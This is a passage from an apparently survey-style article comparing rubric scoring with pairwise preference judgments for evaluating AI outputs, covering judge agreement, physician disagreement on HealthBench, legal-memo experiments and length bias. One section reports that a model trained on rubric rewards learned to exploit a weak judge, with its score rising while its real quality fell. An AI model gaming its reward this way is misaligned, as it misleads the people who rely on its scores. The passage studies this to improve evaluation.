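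### Agreement with other judges and with people

When judges on a panel disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. Han and Kim tested whether clearer wording would bring the judges' scores closer to human scores. They found the parts of a rubric on which five language-model judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them without seeing any human scores. As a control, they applied the same edits to an equal number of other parts.

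On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the targeted edits to the criteria raised the judges' agreement with each other from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The control edits made almost no difference. The judges' agreement with the experts didn't detectably change after the targeted edits (the estimated change was −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021). It was slightly higher after the control edits than after the targeted ones, though that difference could be chance. On HealthBench and a set of casual conversations, the procedure had no reliable effect on either kind of agreement, but it changed only 5 of HealthBench's 34 criteria.

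The editor chose one reading of an ambiguous phrase and all the judges adopted it, but the experts may have had another in mind. Han and Kim therefore recommend using disagreement between judges to find unclear criteria, and using a few human verdicts or the instructions the experts originally received to decide what those criteria should mean.

Human verdicts are an imperfect standard too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on the benchmark's 34 shared criteria. Usually two physicians checked each answer against a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people voting at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. The physicians therefore agreed more often than they would have by chance, but by less than the 22.5%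 figure alone suggests.

The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few harsh graders did not cause the disagreement among physicians. The choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, so a few bad criteria did not cause it either. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variation in verdicts to individual cases. That share includes real differences between good and bad answers, so it doesn't measure how much physicians disagree.

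The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked necessary context or had ambiguous wording, but didn't change when the medicine itself was uncertain. Filling in missing details should therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, since this factor explained about 3% of the variation. If a judge model contradicts one physician, a second physician might well have agreed with the model, and an evaluator with a single human verdict per answer has no way to know.

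### Faults in the list itself

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe nine faults that a list of criteria can have, including overlapping, compound and missing criteria. They look for these faults with methods from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and other mental traits.

One of these methods, the content validity ratio, dates from 1975. A panel of *N* experts decides whether each criterion is essential. If *n* of them call it essential, then:

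ratio = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

In the rice example, if all five panel members consider it essential that the answer is right about reheating, and only one considers it essential to stay under 100 words, the first criterion gets a ratio of 1 and the second gets −0.6. The adviser might then drop the word limit. Other measures identify pairs of criteria with nearly the same meaning, or compare the topics the criteria cover with the goals of the task.

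To check that the measures work, Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics written by human experts and damaged them in known ways. A simple classifier used the changes in 17 measures to identify which of eight faults had been introduced. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 56.7% of the time when asked to name the fault from the rubric alone. The comparison favors the classifier because it had the undamaged rubric as a baseline, which an auditor with a single finished rubric would not have.

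Merging several criteria into one made the rubrics worse but raised their average relevance score. Suppose a task has three goals with importance 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rubric has one criterion for each. The average relevance is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3, or 0.33. A single criterion that covers all three goals scores 1.0, but it leaves the judge with no good verdict for an answer that achieves only two of them. A program that writes rubrics to maximise this score would learn to produce long compound criteria, so Aich and colleagues advise reporting the number of criteria alongside the average.

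They also compared the experts' weights with importance ratings from a panel of five expert roles, all played by GPT-5.5. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the criteria that the panel rated less essential tended to carry more weight. In these cases the human experts and the language model disagreed, and either could be right.

Missing criteria are the hardest fault to find because they don't appear in the rubric being checked. The education researcher Royce Sadler argued in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) that no list drawn up in advance can cover quality, since any list is a selection from a much larger pool of possible criteria. A piece of work may succeed or fail because of something nobody thought to include. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics describes a related theorem. For any fixed list of criteria, there is some possible standard of quality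 that the list's scores don't track at all. The theorem doesn't show that anyone holds that standard, so it rules out a universal rubric but not a good rubric for a particular task.

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied nine people who build AI products. The participants needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but while grading they added new criteria and reinterpreted old ones. A rubric written before anyone has seen an output will miss whatever people would have learned from reading some.

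### Models trained to satisfy rubrics

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training. A model can then learn to exploit any gap between what a criterion says and what the judge accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had just started crediting and counted how many were unanimously denied credit by a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

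| Judge used in training | New credit rejected, medical | New credit rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept rising after real progress had stopped. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

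The judges gave undeserved credit in three ways. In 36% of these errors, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer left unstated, and in 29%, it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The proportions were almost the same for both judges, although the weaker one made about seven times as many of these errors.

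Even after training with a better judge, gpt-oss-120b, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model had become more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. No criterion in these rubrics subtracted points, which may have encouraged the model to mention as much as possible. The judges without a rubric were also language models with their own preferences, so the experiment doesn't establish which version people would prefer. It does show that a rubric score can rise while qualities the rubric neglects decline.

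*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar way to monitor training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another family grade the same answers to unfamiliar questions. If the difference between their scores grows, the model is probably learning to get high scores from the training judge in particular. The researchers also track the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. They caution that the stronger judge can also be wrong.

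### When cheap judges are good enough

Some rubric scores are consistent across judges and accurate on papers whose correct score is known. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six inexpensive model configurations answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then graded all the answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between judges explained 0.2%. More expensive judges gave much the same scores. The judges also gave blank papers zero every time and gave the official answers 99% of full marks on average.

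Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, and it accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect on reliability. When Lin removed the criteria from twelve of the questions but kept the official answer, reliability stayed about the same (0.880 before, 0.888 after). When Lin removed the official answer as well, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. Judges could still assess a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but they struggled with questions they could check only against the official answer.

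Judges using the rubric showed no sign of favouring their own family or rewarding length. One family's answers were more than twice as long as the other's and scored about the same. These results apply to examinations with fairly definite answers. The judges scored all six writers' essays within 0.04 of one another, even with a 26-level rubric. Lin had no human marks to show whether the essays were equally good or the judges were unable to tell them apart.

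Evaluators of open-ended answers can get part of this advantage by writing the answer into the criterion. A judge needs medical knowledge to apply "is medically accurate", but can apply "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" by looking for that statement. Writing such criteria takes expertise. Chen and colleagues report that on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 difficult comparisons, judges were on average 27% more accurate with human-written criteria than with model-written ones. The model-written criteria tended to cover surface features such as format and length, and to omit safety limits and whether the task was feasible. In another experiment that the survey describes, generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 42.9%, from 55.6% without a rubric.

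### Checks that make a criterion score usable

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, combine several safeguards. They turn the rubric into a fixed checklist and store a digital fingerprint of it, so any later change is detectable. The judge has to cite evidence from the text for its verdicts, and software checks the citations where it can. A formula fitted to 200 human-marked examples then converts the results to the human scale.

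On student essays with GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with human marks was 0.71, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.44 when GPT-4o simply read the rubric and gave a score. The simpler method didn't use the 200 examples, but further tests indicated that the examples didn't fully explain the gap. With the fitted formula, auditors can no longer get the final score by adding up points. In the citation check, software can confirm that a passage exists but not that it satisfies the criterion.

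An auditor who wants to rely on individual criterion scores could ask the evaluator to:

1. Revise the criteria on practice outputs, then lock them before scoring the systems under comparison.
2. Plant answers with known verdicts, including a blank answer, an expert's answer, and pairs that differ only on the criterion in question.
3. Judge a sample again with the criteria separated, shuffled and reworded, and report how many verdicts change.
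4. Have at least two qualified people judge the sample independently, and publish their agreement with each other beside the judge's agreement with them.
5. Repeat the scoring with a judge from another developer, and compare the ranking with one from judges who haven't seen the rubric.

The sample has to be large enough to estimate how often the judge agrees with people on each kind of criterion. If a judge matches people on 18 of 20 verdicts, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If it matches them on 90 of 100, the range narrows to 83–94%. Many HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, so nobody can collect 100 verdicts on each. An evaluator can instead group similar criteria, such as those about doses, referrals or tone, and report the judge's error rate for each group.

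## Experiments that apply both methods to the same work

Suppose a group of lawyers prefers memo A to memo B, but B earns more points on a rubric. A researcher has no neutral way to decide which method picked the better memo, because each method defines quality differently. A preference test defines the better memo as the one experts choose, while a rubric defines it as the one that earns more points on the chosen criteria. Using one method to test the other therefore assumes that the first method's definition is correct.

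*Peering Through Preferences* (2024) reports that preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with those inferred from rankings 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators. In some cases, people rated the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one when they compared the two.

Researchers get round the problem in three ways:

- They measure how well judges agree with each other under each method. This needs no outside standard, but judges can share a mistake.
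- They compare both sets of results with an outside criterion, such as an answer key, other experts' ratings or later citations. The criterion may be flawed, or may resemble one of the methods and so favour it.
- They create outputs that differ in quality by design, and check which method puts them in the intended order. This works only if the outputs really differ in the intended way.

### Thirty legal tasks judged both ways

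For JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 produce outputs of different quality for 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, such as finding the clauses in a contract that a change of ownership would trigger. The instructions asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. The model wrote 50 responses to each task at each level, so that the result wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad response.

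The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level, then either scored all three against an expert's rubric or compared them in pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. Together they produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
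| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

In the first row, a lawyer's rubric scores match the intended order when the better output gets more points, and a tie counts as half a match. Guessing would give 50%. The gap of 12.7 percentage points has a 95% interval of 6.7 to 18.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, about a third of the preferences went against the intended order.

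The intended order has its own weakness as a standard for judging the two methods, because part of the evidence that the levels differed came from pairwise comparison, one of the methods being tested. To check that the levels were distinguishable, Yang and colleagues relied on one legal expert's assessment and on GPT-5.4, which compared outputs in pairs. GPT-5.4 preferred excellent to good outputs 69 times out of 100, and good to intermediate ones 67 times. The researchers deliberately kept the levels close, because obvious differences would have made the comparisons trivial.

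### Why pooling makes the gap look larger

A 13-percentage-point difference between single judgments became a difference between an almost perfect correlation and a very weak one, mostly because of pooling.

About 17 lawyers judged each task by each method. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each has a 67% chance of choosing the better output, the majority will choose it about 93% of the time. If each has a 54% chance, the majority will choose it only about 64% of the time. Pooling their judgments therefore widens the gap from 13 points to 29. The actual results were similar. Pooled preferences ranked the excellent output above the intermediate one on 97% of tasks, while average rubric scores did so on 57%.

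The two measures also have different scales. Guessing scores 50% on the first and 0 on the second, so 54.2% and 0.150 are both close to chance.

Yang and colleagues point out that the pooled correlation for preferences would approach 1 as more lawyers voted, as long as the votes were independent and more likely to be right than wrong on every pair. The correlation of 0.908 is therefore encouraging for someone who wants to rank systems using many votes, but a law firm that asks one partner to compare two memos should expect a result closer to the 67%.

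More lawyers would also make the average rubric score more precise, but they wouldn't correct for criteria that miss what makes the excellent outputs better. Pooling votes can't correct a bias that voters share, either.

### Why the rubric scores missed the intended order

Most criteria didn't separate excellent outputs from intermediate ones. Yang and colleagues compared the points that the two received on the same criterion. The points were equal in 75.4% of comparisons, higher for the excellent output in 14.1%, and lower in 10.5%. A criterion such as "identifies the notice period" can produce equal points because a shallow memo and a careful one can both meet it.

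Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% concerned one of the six qualities that the instructions varied. Most of these were about completeness, so qualities such as nuance may have had little effect on the scores. The lawyers' rubric scores weren't bunched near the maximum, and removing penalties for faults barely improved the order.

Penalties mattered much more when GPT-5.4 filled in the rubrics. In those rubrics, excellent outputs earned an average of 10.3 points and lost 3.0, for a net 7.3, while intermediate outputs earned 9.4 and lost 1.9, for a net 7.5. Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks on which excellent outputs scored above intermediate ones from 37% to 83%. Excellent outputs could have drawn more penalties because there is more to criticise in a longer and more ambitious memo, but the published averages don't establish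 this.

All eight model judges matched the intended order more often when they compared outputs than when they used the rubrics. GPT-5.4 matched it in 59.9% of its comparisons and 42.7% of its rubric judgments, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 89.0% and 46.5%. An earlier Claude model wrote all the outputs, and Claude Opus 4.8 may be good at recognising what a related model writes when asked for excellence, so its high figure doesn't show that it judges legal work better than the lawyers.

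The results by experience raise a similar doubt. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice matched the intended order in 74.3% of their comparisons, but those with at least 20 years matched it in 55.7%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could reflect a few individuals. It could also mean that the most experienced lawyers value something other than what Claude produces at the "excellent" setting.

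### What happened when the weaker output was longer

In the original comparisons, the higher-level output was longer 99.3% of the time, and excellent outputs were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Always picking the longer output would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers' choices did.

To find out how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues kept each excellent output and had the model write a longer version of the weaker, intermediate one. They set its length so that it would exceed the excellent output by about as much as it had previously fallen short. If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the intermediate one had 600, the new intermediate output would have about 1,400. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. They had chosen the excellent output in 70.3% of the original versions, but only 43.7% of the new ones.

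A simple model divides the original advantage into two parts. Let *L* be the number of percentage points that being longer adds to an output's win rate, and let *Q* be the advantage that the excellent output has for every other reason. The model is symmetric, because it assumes that being shorter costs the excellent output exactly as much as being longer helped it:

before: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

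after: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2*L* = 26.6, so *L* is 13.3 and *Q* is 7.0. In this model, length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. That estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%. The model also predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent output 57% of the time if both outputs had the same length.

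This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because the quality of legal work often depends on handling edge cases and reasoning carefully, which takes space. A lawyer who chooses the longer memo because it deals with an exception that the other ignores is rewarding substance, but the model counts that choice under *L*.

Rewriting may also have changed the quality of the weaker output. Suppose the extra words included useful analysis that lowered the excellent output's other advantage, *Q*, by 5 points. The same two win rates would then imply that *L* is 10.8 and the original *Q* was 9.5, so length would account for 53% of the advantage instead of 66%. If the extra words were mostly padding that annoyed the lawyers, the true effect of length would be larger than the model estimates. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases.

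The predicted 57% is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, but the two figures don't establish that length explains nearly all of the advantage of preferences, because the follow-up covered only some of the pairs and the lawyers judged them only by preference. Rubric scores may also depend on length, since a longer memo has more chances to mention what a criterion requires. Scoring the lengthened outputs with the rubrics would test this.

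### What JudgmentBench leaves open, and its case for rubrics

The instructions for JudgmentBench raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real memos are often uneven, with deep analysis but careless wording, for example, and Yang and colleagues think the advantage of preferences might shrink for such work. They tested outputs that were strong in some qualities and weak in others, using GPT-5.4 as the judge, and found a similar gap, 58% for comparisons against 45% for rubrics. However, no lawyers judged these outputs, and a model still wrote them by following instructions.

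The experiment tested only one set of rubrics, written for BigLaw Bench. Other rubrics, such as ones with criteria about depth of reasoning, might have separated the levels more clearly. The tasks also come from the practice of large American firms and leave out areas such as criminal, family and immigration law. The results are therefore strong evidence about these rubrics and outputs, but weaker evidence about rubrics in general.

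Yang and colleagues argue that criterion verdicts are still valuable where people affected by a system need to understand what its evaluation measures. Because the lawyers recorded points for each criterion, the researchers could see that three-quarters of the criterion comparisons were tied and could start looking for the reason. The preferences contained no similar clue about length, so the researchers needed a new experiment to investigate it.

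### How surface features mislead pairwise judges

Experiments with language-model judges also suggest that comparing answers can magnify the effect of style. These experiments compare pairwise verdicts with direct assessment, in which the judge gives each answer one overall score. Because they don't use a list of criteria, they can show whether seeing the answers side by side matters, but not whether a detailed rubric would help.

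Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for chatbots. They recorded which answer in each pair a judge model preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering style, with instructions not to change the facts or correct any errors. The judge switched its preference to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers directly, and in about 9% when it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

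A low flip rate doesn't necessarily make a judge better, because a judge that gave every answer the same score would have a flip rate of zero. In another test, where both answers in each pair followed their formatting instructions equally well, judges that scored answers separately gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of the pairs, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. Identical scores were correct here, but a judge that can't detect small differences could also produce them.

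Tripathi and colleagues therefore added answers that broke one, two or all three of their formatting instructions, which software can check. Without restyling, both methods were good at identifying the better answer, especially when the other had broken several instructions. Making the faulty answer more assertive sharply reduced pairwise accuracy, most of all when that answer broke only one or two instructions, but hardly changed the accuracy of separate scores. On this task, at least, separate scoring was more robust and could still distinguish better answers from worse ones. The four judges came from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

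Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *The Comparative Trap* that the better method depends on the kind of answers being judged. They used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary answers from MT-Bench and 319 pairs from LLMBar in which one answer looks good but doesn't do what the user asked. In one of their illustrations, one answer is a friendly full sentence that gives the wrong derivative of 2x² + 5x, and the other is just the correct expression, 4x + 5. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the human label.

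| Method | Ordinary pairs | Deceptive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two answers | 67.9% | 77.7% |
| Score each answer separately | 54.6% | 82.8% |

Comparison did better on ordinary pairs for four of the five models, while separate scoring did better on deceptive pairs for all five. On the deceptive pairs, separate scoring led by 16.3 percentage points for GPT-3.5 but only 1.9 for GPT-4o, the strongest of the five on these pairs. Better judges may therefore have less need of separate scoring to avoid being misled by style.

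The result for ordinary pairs needs more caution because the labels were human preferences. If people chose an answer partly for its confident tone, a pairwise judge that also favored confidence would agree with them more often. Jeong and colleagues also used raw scores for the ordinary pairs, but for the deceptive pairs they used finer scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each rating. Raw scores tie more easily, which may have put separate scoring at a disadvantage on ordinary pairs.

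Pairwise judges often noticed the flaws in the worse answer but gave them too little weight and chose it anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 incorrect verdicts and found that 64 accurately described those flaws.

### Better ordering, or only better-spread scores?

Comparison can look more accurate simply because it spreads outputs over a wider scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) tested this on 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. GPT-4o-mini read the abstracts, rated each paper from 1 to 10 and, separately, compared papers in pairs. Huang and Zhou turned the comparisons into Elo ratings and stretched those to run from 1 to 10.

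Both methods were tested against the average score from human reviewers. They ordered the papers about equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.422 for direct ratings and 0.410 for Elo scores from the comparisons. But when a score of at least 6 counted as acceptance, the direct ratings rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while the comparisons rejected 66.4%.

Direct rating failed here because the model gave 97% of the papers a score between 6 and 8, so almost everything passed. The Elo scores were spread out partly because the researchers had stretched them to fill the scale. Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions, giving each method its own cut-off so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers' scores would. Agreement with the reviewers was 0.112 for direct ratings and 0.079 for Elo, where 0 is chance and 1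 is perfect. Direct rating also needed only 24% as many requests to the model. On the smaller sample, averaging five direct ratings per paper, which matched Elo's number of requests, raised the rank correlation to 0.482.

Neither method was good enough to make decisions. Rejecting every paper would have matched the reviewers' scores more often than any of the methods did, even with the adjusted cut-offs. The outside criterion was also an average of separate ratings, so it may have favoured direct rating, just as the human preferences in MT-Bench may have favoured comparison. When Huang and Zhou instead used citations for 126 of the papers, Elo had the higher correlation, 0.308 against 0.238. Elo also agreed better with the reviewers on those 126 papers, so the choice of papers may matter as much as the criterion.

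Scores can bunch together even with a detailed rubric. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, asked 15 models to propose explanations for incomplete evidence, such as the logs from a failing server. A language model judged the proposals by comparing pairs and by scoring each one from 1 to 5. It used the same six criteria for both methods, including whether the evidence supported an explanation and whether the explanations were distinct. In the three scientific fields, 95% to 98% of the rubric assessments were 4 or higher.

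The comparisons produced gaps of 345 to 490 rating points between the best and worst models in each field, while the average rubric scores differed by less than one point. Zhong and colleagues divide the first gap by the second and describe the rubric scores as 430 to 725 times more compressed. That ratio means little, because the number of rating points depends on an arbitrary scale. A small difference between average scores can still be reliable if it is consistent across hundreds of cases.

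The change in the rankings is more informative. The correlation between the two rankings in each field ranged from 0.52 to 0.82, so they put between 9% and 24% of model pairs in opposite orders. Both methods used the same criteria, so changing only the form of the judgment can change the result. Experts also judged 1,500 pairs, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the model judge's across all fields. This agreement supports using the model in place of experts, but it doesn't show that comparison was the better method, because the experts compared pairs too.

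### Agreement between judges in education and AI

*A Collaboratively-Derived Research Agenda for E-assessment in Undergraduate Mathematics* reports that researchers in mathematics education value comparison for assessing achievements that are hard to define in advance, such as conceptual understanding. In *The Problem of Assessing Problem Solving*, Jones and Inglis (2015) gave 750 secondary-school students an unusually open mathematics paper. Experts assessed the work both by comparing pairs and with a detailed marking procedure. Comparison did well on the researchers' measures of reliability and validity. The examiners wrote less structured questions than usual when they no longer needed a mark scheme. A rubric can therefore narrow an evaluation, because evaluators may avoid tasks that are hard to write criteria for.

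High reliability takes many comparisons. *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement* (Verhavert et al., 2019) combined the results of 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Each comparison involves two pieces, so 100 essays would need 500 to 700 comparisons to reach 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach 0.90.

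These figures describe the final scale, not a single judge's choices. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025), which analyses 101 data sets from several disciplines, discusses two common ways to estimate reliability. Scale separation reliability compares the spread of the final scores with their estimated error. For split-halves reliability, researchers divide the judges into two groups, build a scale from each group's choices, and check how closely the scales agree. Neither measure can detect a bias that all the judges share.

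Language-model judges also tend to agree more when they compare. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, separated the variation in scores that reflects differences between AI systems from the variation that arises when judges favour different systems. If *S* is the first amount and *J* is the second, the highest reliability that a single judge can reach, however many questions it marks, is:

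*S* / (*S* + *J*)

Adding questions doesn't help beyond this limit, because a judge that consistently favours one system will favour it on the new questions too. In a pairwise test, *S* was 0.0801 and *J* was 0.0011, which gives a limit of 0.986. When judges instead gave each answer to MT-Bench's questions one overall score from 0 to 5, the limit was 0.798 with six current models as judges and 0.600 with a panel of nine that included an outdated judge and a deliberately weak one.

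The advantage was smaller on two other question sets, where the six current judges reached limits of 0.918 and 0.929 with single scores. The pairwise test included only 11 systems and four judges, and its 95% interval starts at 0.934, so the gap could be slight. Using MT-Bench's own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers for some questions raised the limit for single scores from 0.623 to 0.798 on the same systems, questions and judges. An evaluator who finds single scores unreliable could therefore improve the scoring instructions before switching to comparisons.

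The pairwise judges also consistently favored the answer shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer was in that position. Anand found that the median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates was only 7.0 points, so an evaluator who doesn't show each pair in both orders could mistake the effect of position for a real improvement. Order can affect rubric scores too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that changing the order of the rubric's scoring options changed the top answer for 15% to 41% of prompts.

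### Conditions that favour each method

Preference ranking has the clearest advantage over rubrics when evaluators want to order a few outputs, can collect many independent judgments, and can't easily put the relevant differences into words. The advantage is less certain when a developer has tuned a system's style to win votes. Criteria that a judge can check in the text are then more useful, if someone has identified what a good answer must contain.

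Some decisions need a fixed standard, which comparisons alone don't supply. Ranking three medical chatbots doesn't show whether any is safe enough to use. A rubric can include a minimum requirement, but an evaluator still has to check that the pass mark separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Without that check, evaluators can end up with scores that barely separate the work, as with the conference papers that almost all scored between 6 and 8.

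Which method is faster depends on the number of outputs. Comparing every pair among *k* outputs takes *k*(*k* − 1)/2 judgments, while scoring each output once takes *k*, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. At the median times in JudgmentBench, comparing every pair would be faster for up to five outputs. With six, both methods would take just under half an hour, and with ten, comparison would take about 86 minutes and scoring about 47.

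Evaluators with many outputs don't compare every pair, but they need enough comparisons per output. Verhavert and colleagues' figures imply that 100 memos would need 500 to 700 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, which would take 16 to 22 hours at the lawyers' pace. Scoring each memo once would take about 8 hours but would be less reliable, since agreement was 0.442 when several lawyers in JudgmentBench scored the same output. By the usual formula for averaging raters, three scores per memo would raise reliability to about 0.70 and take about 24 hours. This estimate combines figures from school assessments and legal work, so it is only approximate, but it suggests that comparison saves much less time on a large set of memos than the median times per judgment imply.

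## Combining preferences with criteria

An evaluator who has the resources for both preference rankings and rubric scores can combine them in several ways. Judges can give a preference on each criterion, past votes can supply the criteria for a rubric, and criterion scores can help explain overall judgments or make them comparable. Combining the methods can make up for what one of them lacks, but it can also carry over that method's faults.

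### A preference on each criterion

HUMAINE's participants chose a winner on four fixed criteria as well as overall. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, instead let the criteria change with each pair of answers. Their method needs a request, two answers, a language-model judge, and a guideline on how to write criteria and which faults no answer may have. The judge then works in three steps:

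1. It lists the important differences between the answers.
2. It turns them into criteria and gives each a weight.
3. It compares the answers on each criterion, from −2 (A is much worse) to +2 (A is much better).

Software outside the judge combines the verdicts *v* and weights *w*:

score = (*w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

For the rice answers, the judge might give accuracy a weight of 5 and clarity a weight of 3. If A is much better on accuracy (+2) and slightly worse on clarity (−1), its score is (10 − 3)/8, or 0.88. A wins, and the per-criterion scores show where it was worse. The judge sees every pair in both orders, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts contradict each other.

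The full method scored 90.7 on RewardBench v2, a public test of AI judges. It scored 88.9 when the judge skipped the list of differences, and 86.1 when the judge scored each answer separately. Much of the performance came from the guideline, which Jia and colleagues had refined by trying many edits and keeping those that best matched about 2,000 human preferences. With the original guideline, the method scored 85.4. Its standard of quality therefore partly summarizes what those people preferred.

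The changing criteria are also a weakness. A may beat B on some criteria and C on others, so no single list defines what a high rank means. An auditor has to read the guideline and a sample of the criteria written under it. The judge also writes the criteria after reading both answers, so it can choose ones that suit an answer it already favours.

Fixed criteria avoid that problem, but a verdict on one criterion can still influence the verdict on another. For *SurveyLens* (2026), a test of AI-written literature surveys, experts compared pairs of surveys on outline, content and references. Their choices on outline and content matched 69.4% of the time, against 55.6% for content and references. The researchers suspect that section titles influenced the experts' view of the content. The matching choices don't prove this influence, because well-organised surveys may also have better content.

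### Deriving a rubric from past votes

Many evaluators already have preference votes but no criteria. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns 1,000 pairs of answers, each with a human's choice, into a reusable rubric of about 20 criteria. For every pair, a language model names 5 to 15 criteria on which the answers differ and scores both answers on each from 0 to 10. The system groups similar criteria and merges two only if no answer could do well on one and badly on the other. It then selects a varied set from the criteria that recur across many pairs. On one data set, UltraFeedback, merging reduced 3,151 criteria to 711. Only 40 of those were common enough to consider, and 20 made the final list.

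Roy and colleagues also provide an audit that works for any reusable rubric. It has four parts:

- For structure, three models check whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, is free of contradictions, has clear limits, and is concrete enough to apply to the answer at hand.
- For reliability, the researchers compare different judges, repeated runs of one judge, and reworded versions of each criterion.
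- For fit to preferences, they measure how often a judge with the rubric picks the answer that people chose, on new pairs. They also check how many criteria apply to a typical prompt and how many distinct qualities the scores reflect.
- For robustness, an attacking model writes answers meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. The "fool rate" is the share of attempts that score at least 7 out of 10 and that another model labels as exploits.

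The fool rates are approximate. When three people checked 42 answers, they agreed with 16 of the 22 exploit labels.

None of the six rubric sources that Roy and colleagues audited ranked first on every measure. Two, AgentEval and Inverse CAI, produced rubrics that were universal but shallow. AgentEval's four criteria were so general that, on average, 82% of them applied to a prompt from UltraFeedback and 88% to a prompt from an unrelated data set. Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria were too narrow, and only 3% of them, or less than one criterion, applied to a typical prompt. Of the 20 criteria in PReMISE's rubric, 58% applied, or between 11 and 12.

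Yet judges with Auto-Rubric's list predicted human choices best, at 68.7%. A list that almost never applies can't have contributed much, and the results without any rubric support this. Roy and colleagues tested three judge models with two instruction formats. In the five combinations with a usable baseline, judges averaged 68.7% without a rubric and 68.5% with PReMISE's best rubric. Accurate predictions from a judge with a rubric therefore don't show that the rubric helped, and an evaluator has to run the same judge without it to find out.

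PReMISE's first list lowered the judges' average accuracy to 65.0%. Some of its criteria often distinguished between two answers without favouring the one people chose. For example, many pairs may differ in brevity, but people may choose the shorter answer only half the time. Roy and colleagues therefore kept only criteria on which the chosen answer usually scored higher, and average accuracy rose to 68.6% across all six combinations.

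A second repair rewords the criteria to block exploits. An editing model might specify that bullet points earn nothing if they add no content, or cap the score of an answer that contains a false claim. These edits lowered the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0% and left agreement between judges almost unchanged. They didn't improve the prediction of votes, which shows that fitting preferences and resisting manipulation are separate goals.

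### Why a derived rubric can inherit bias

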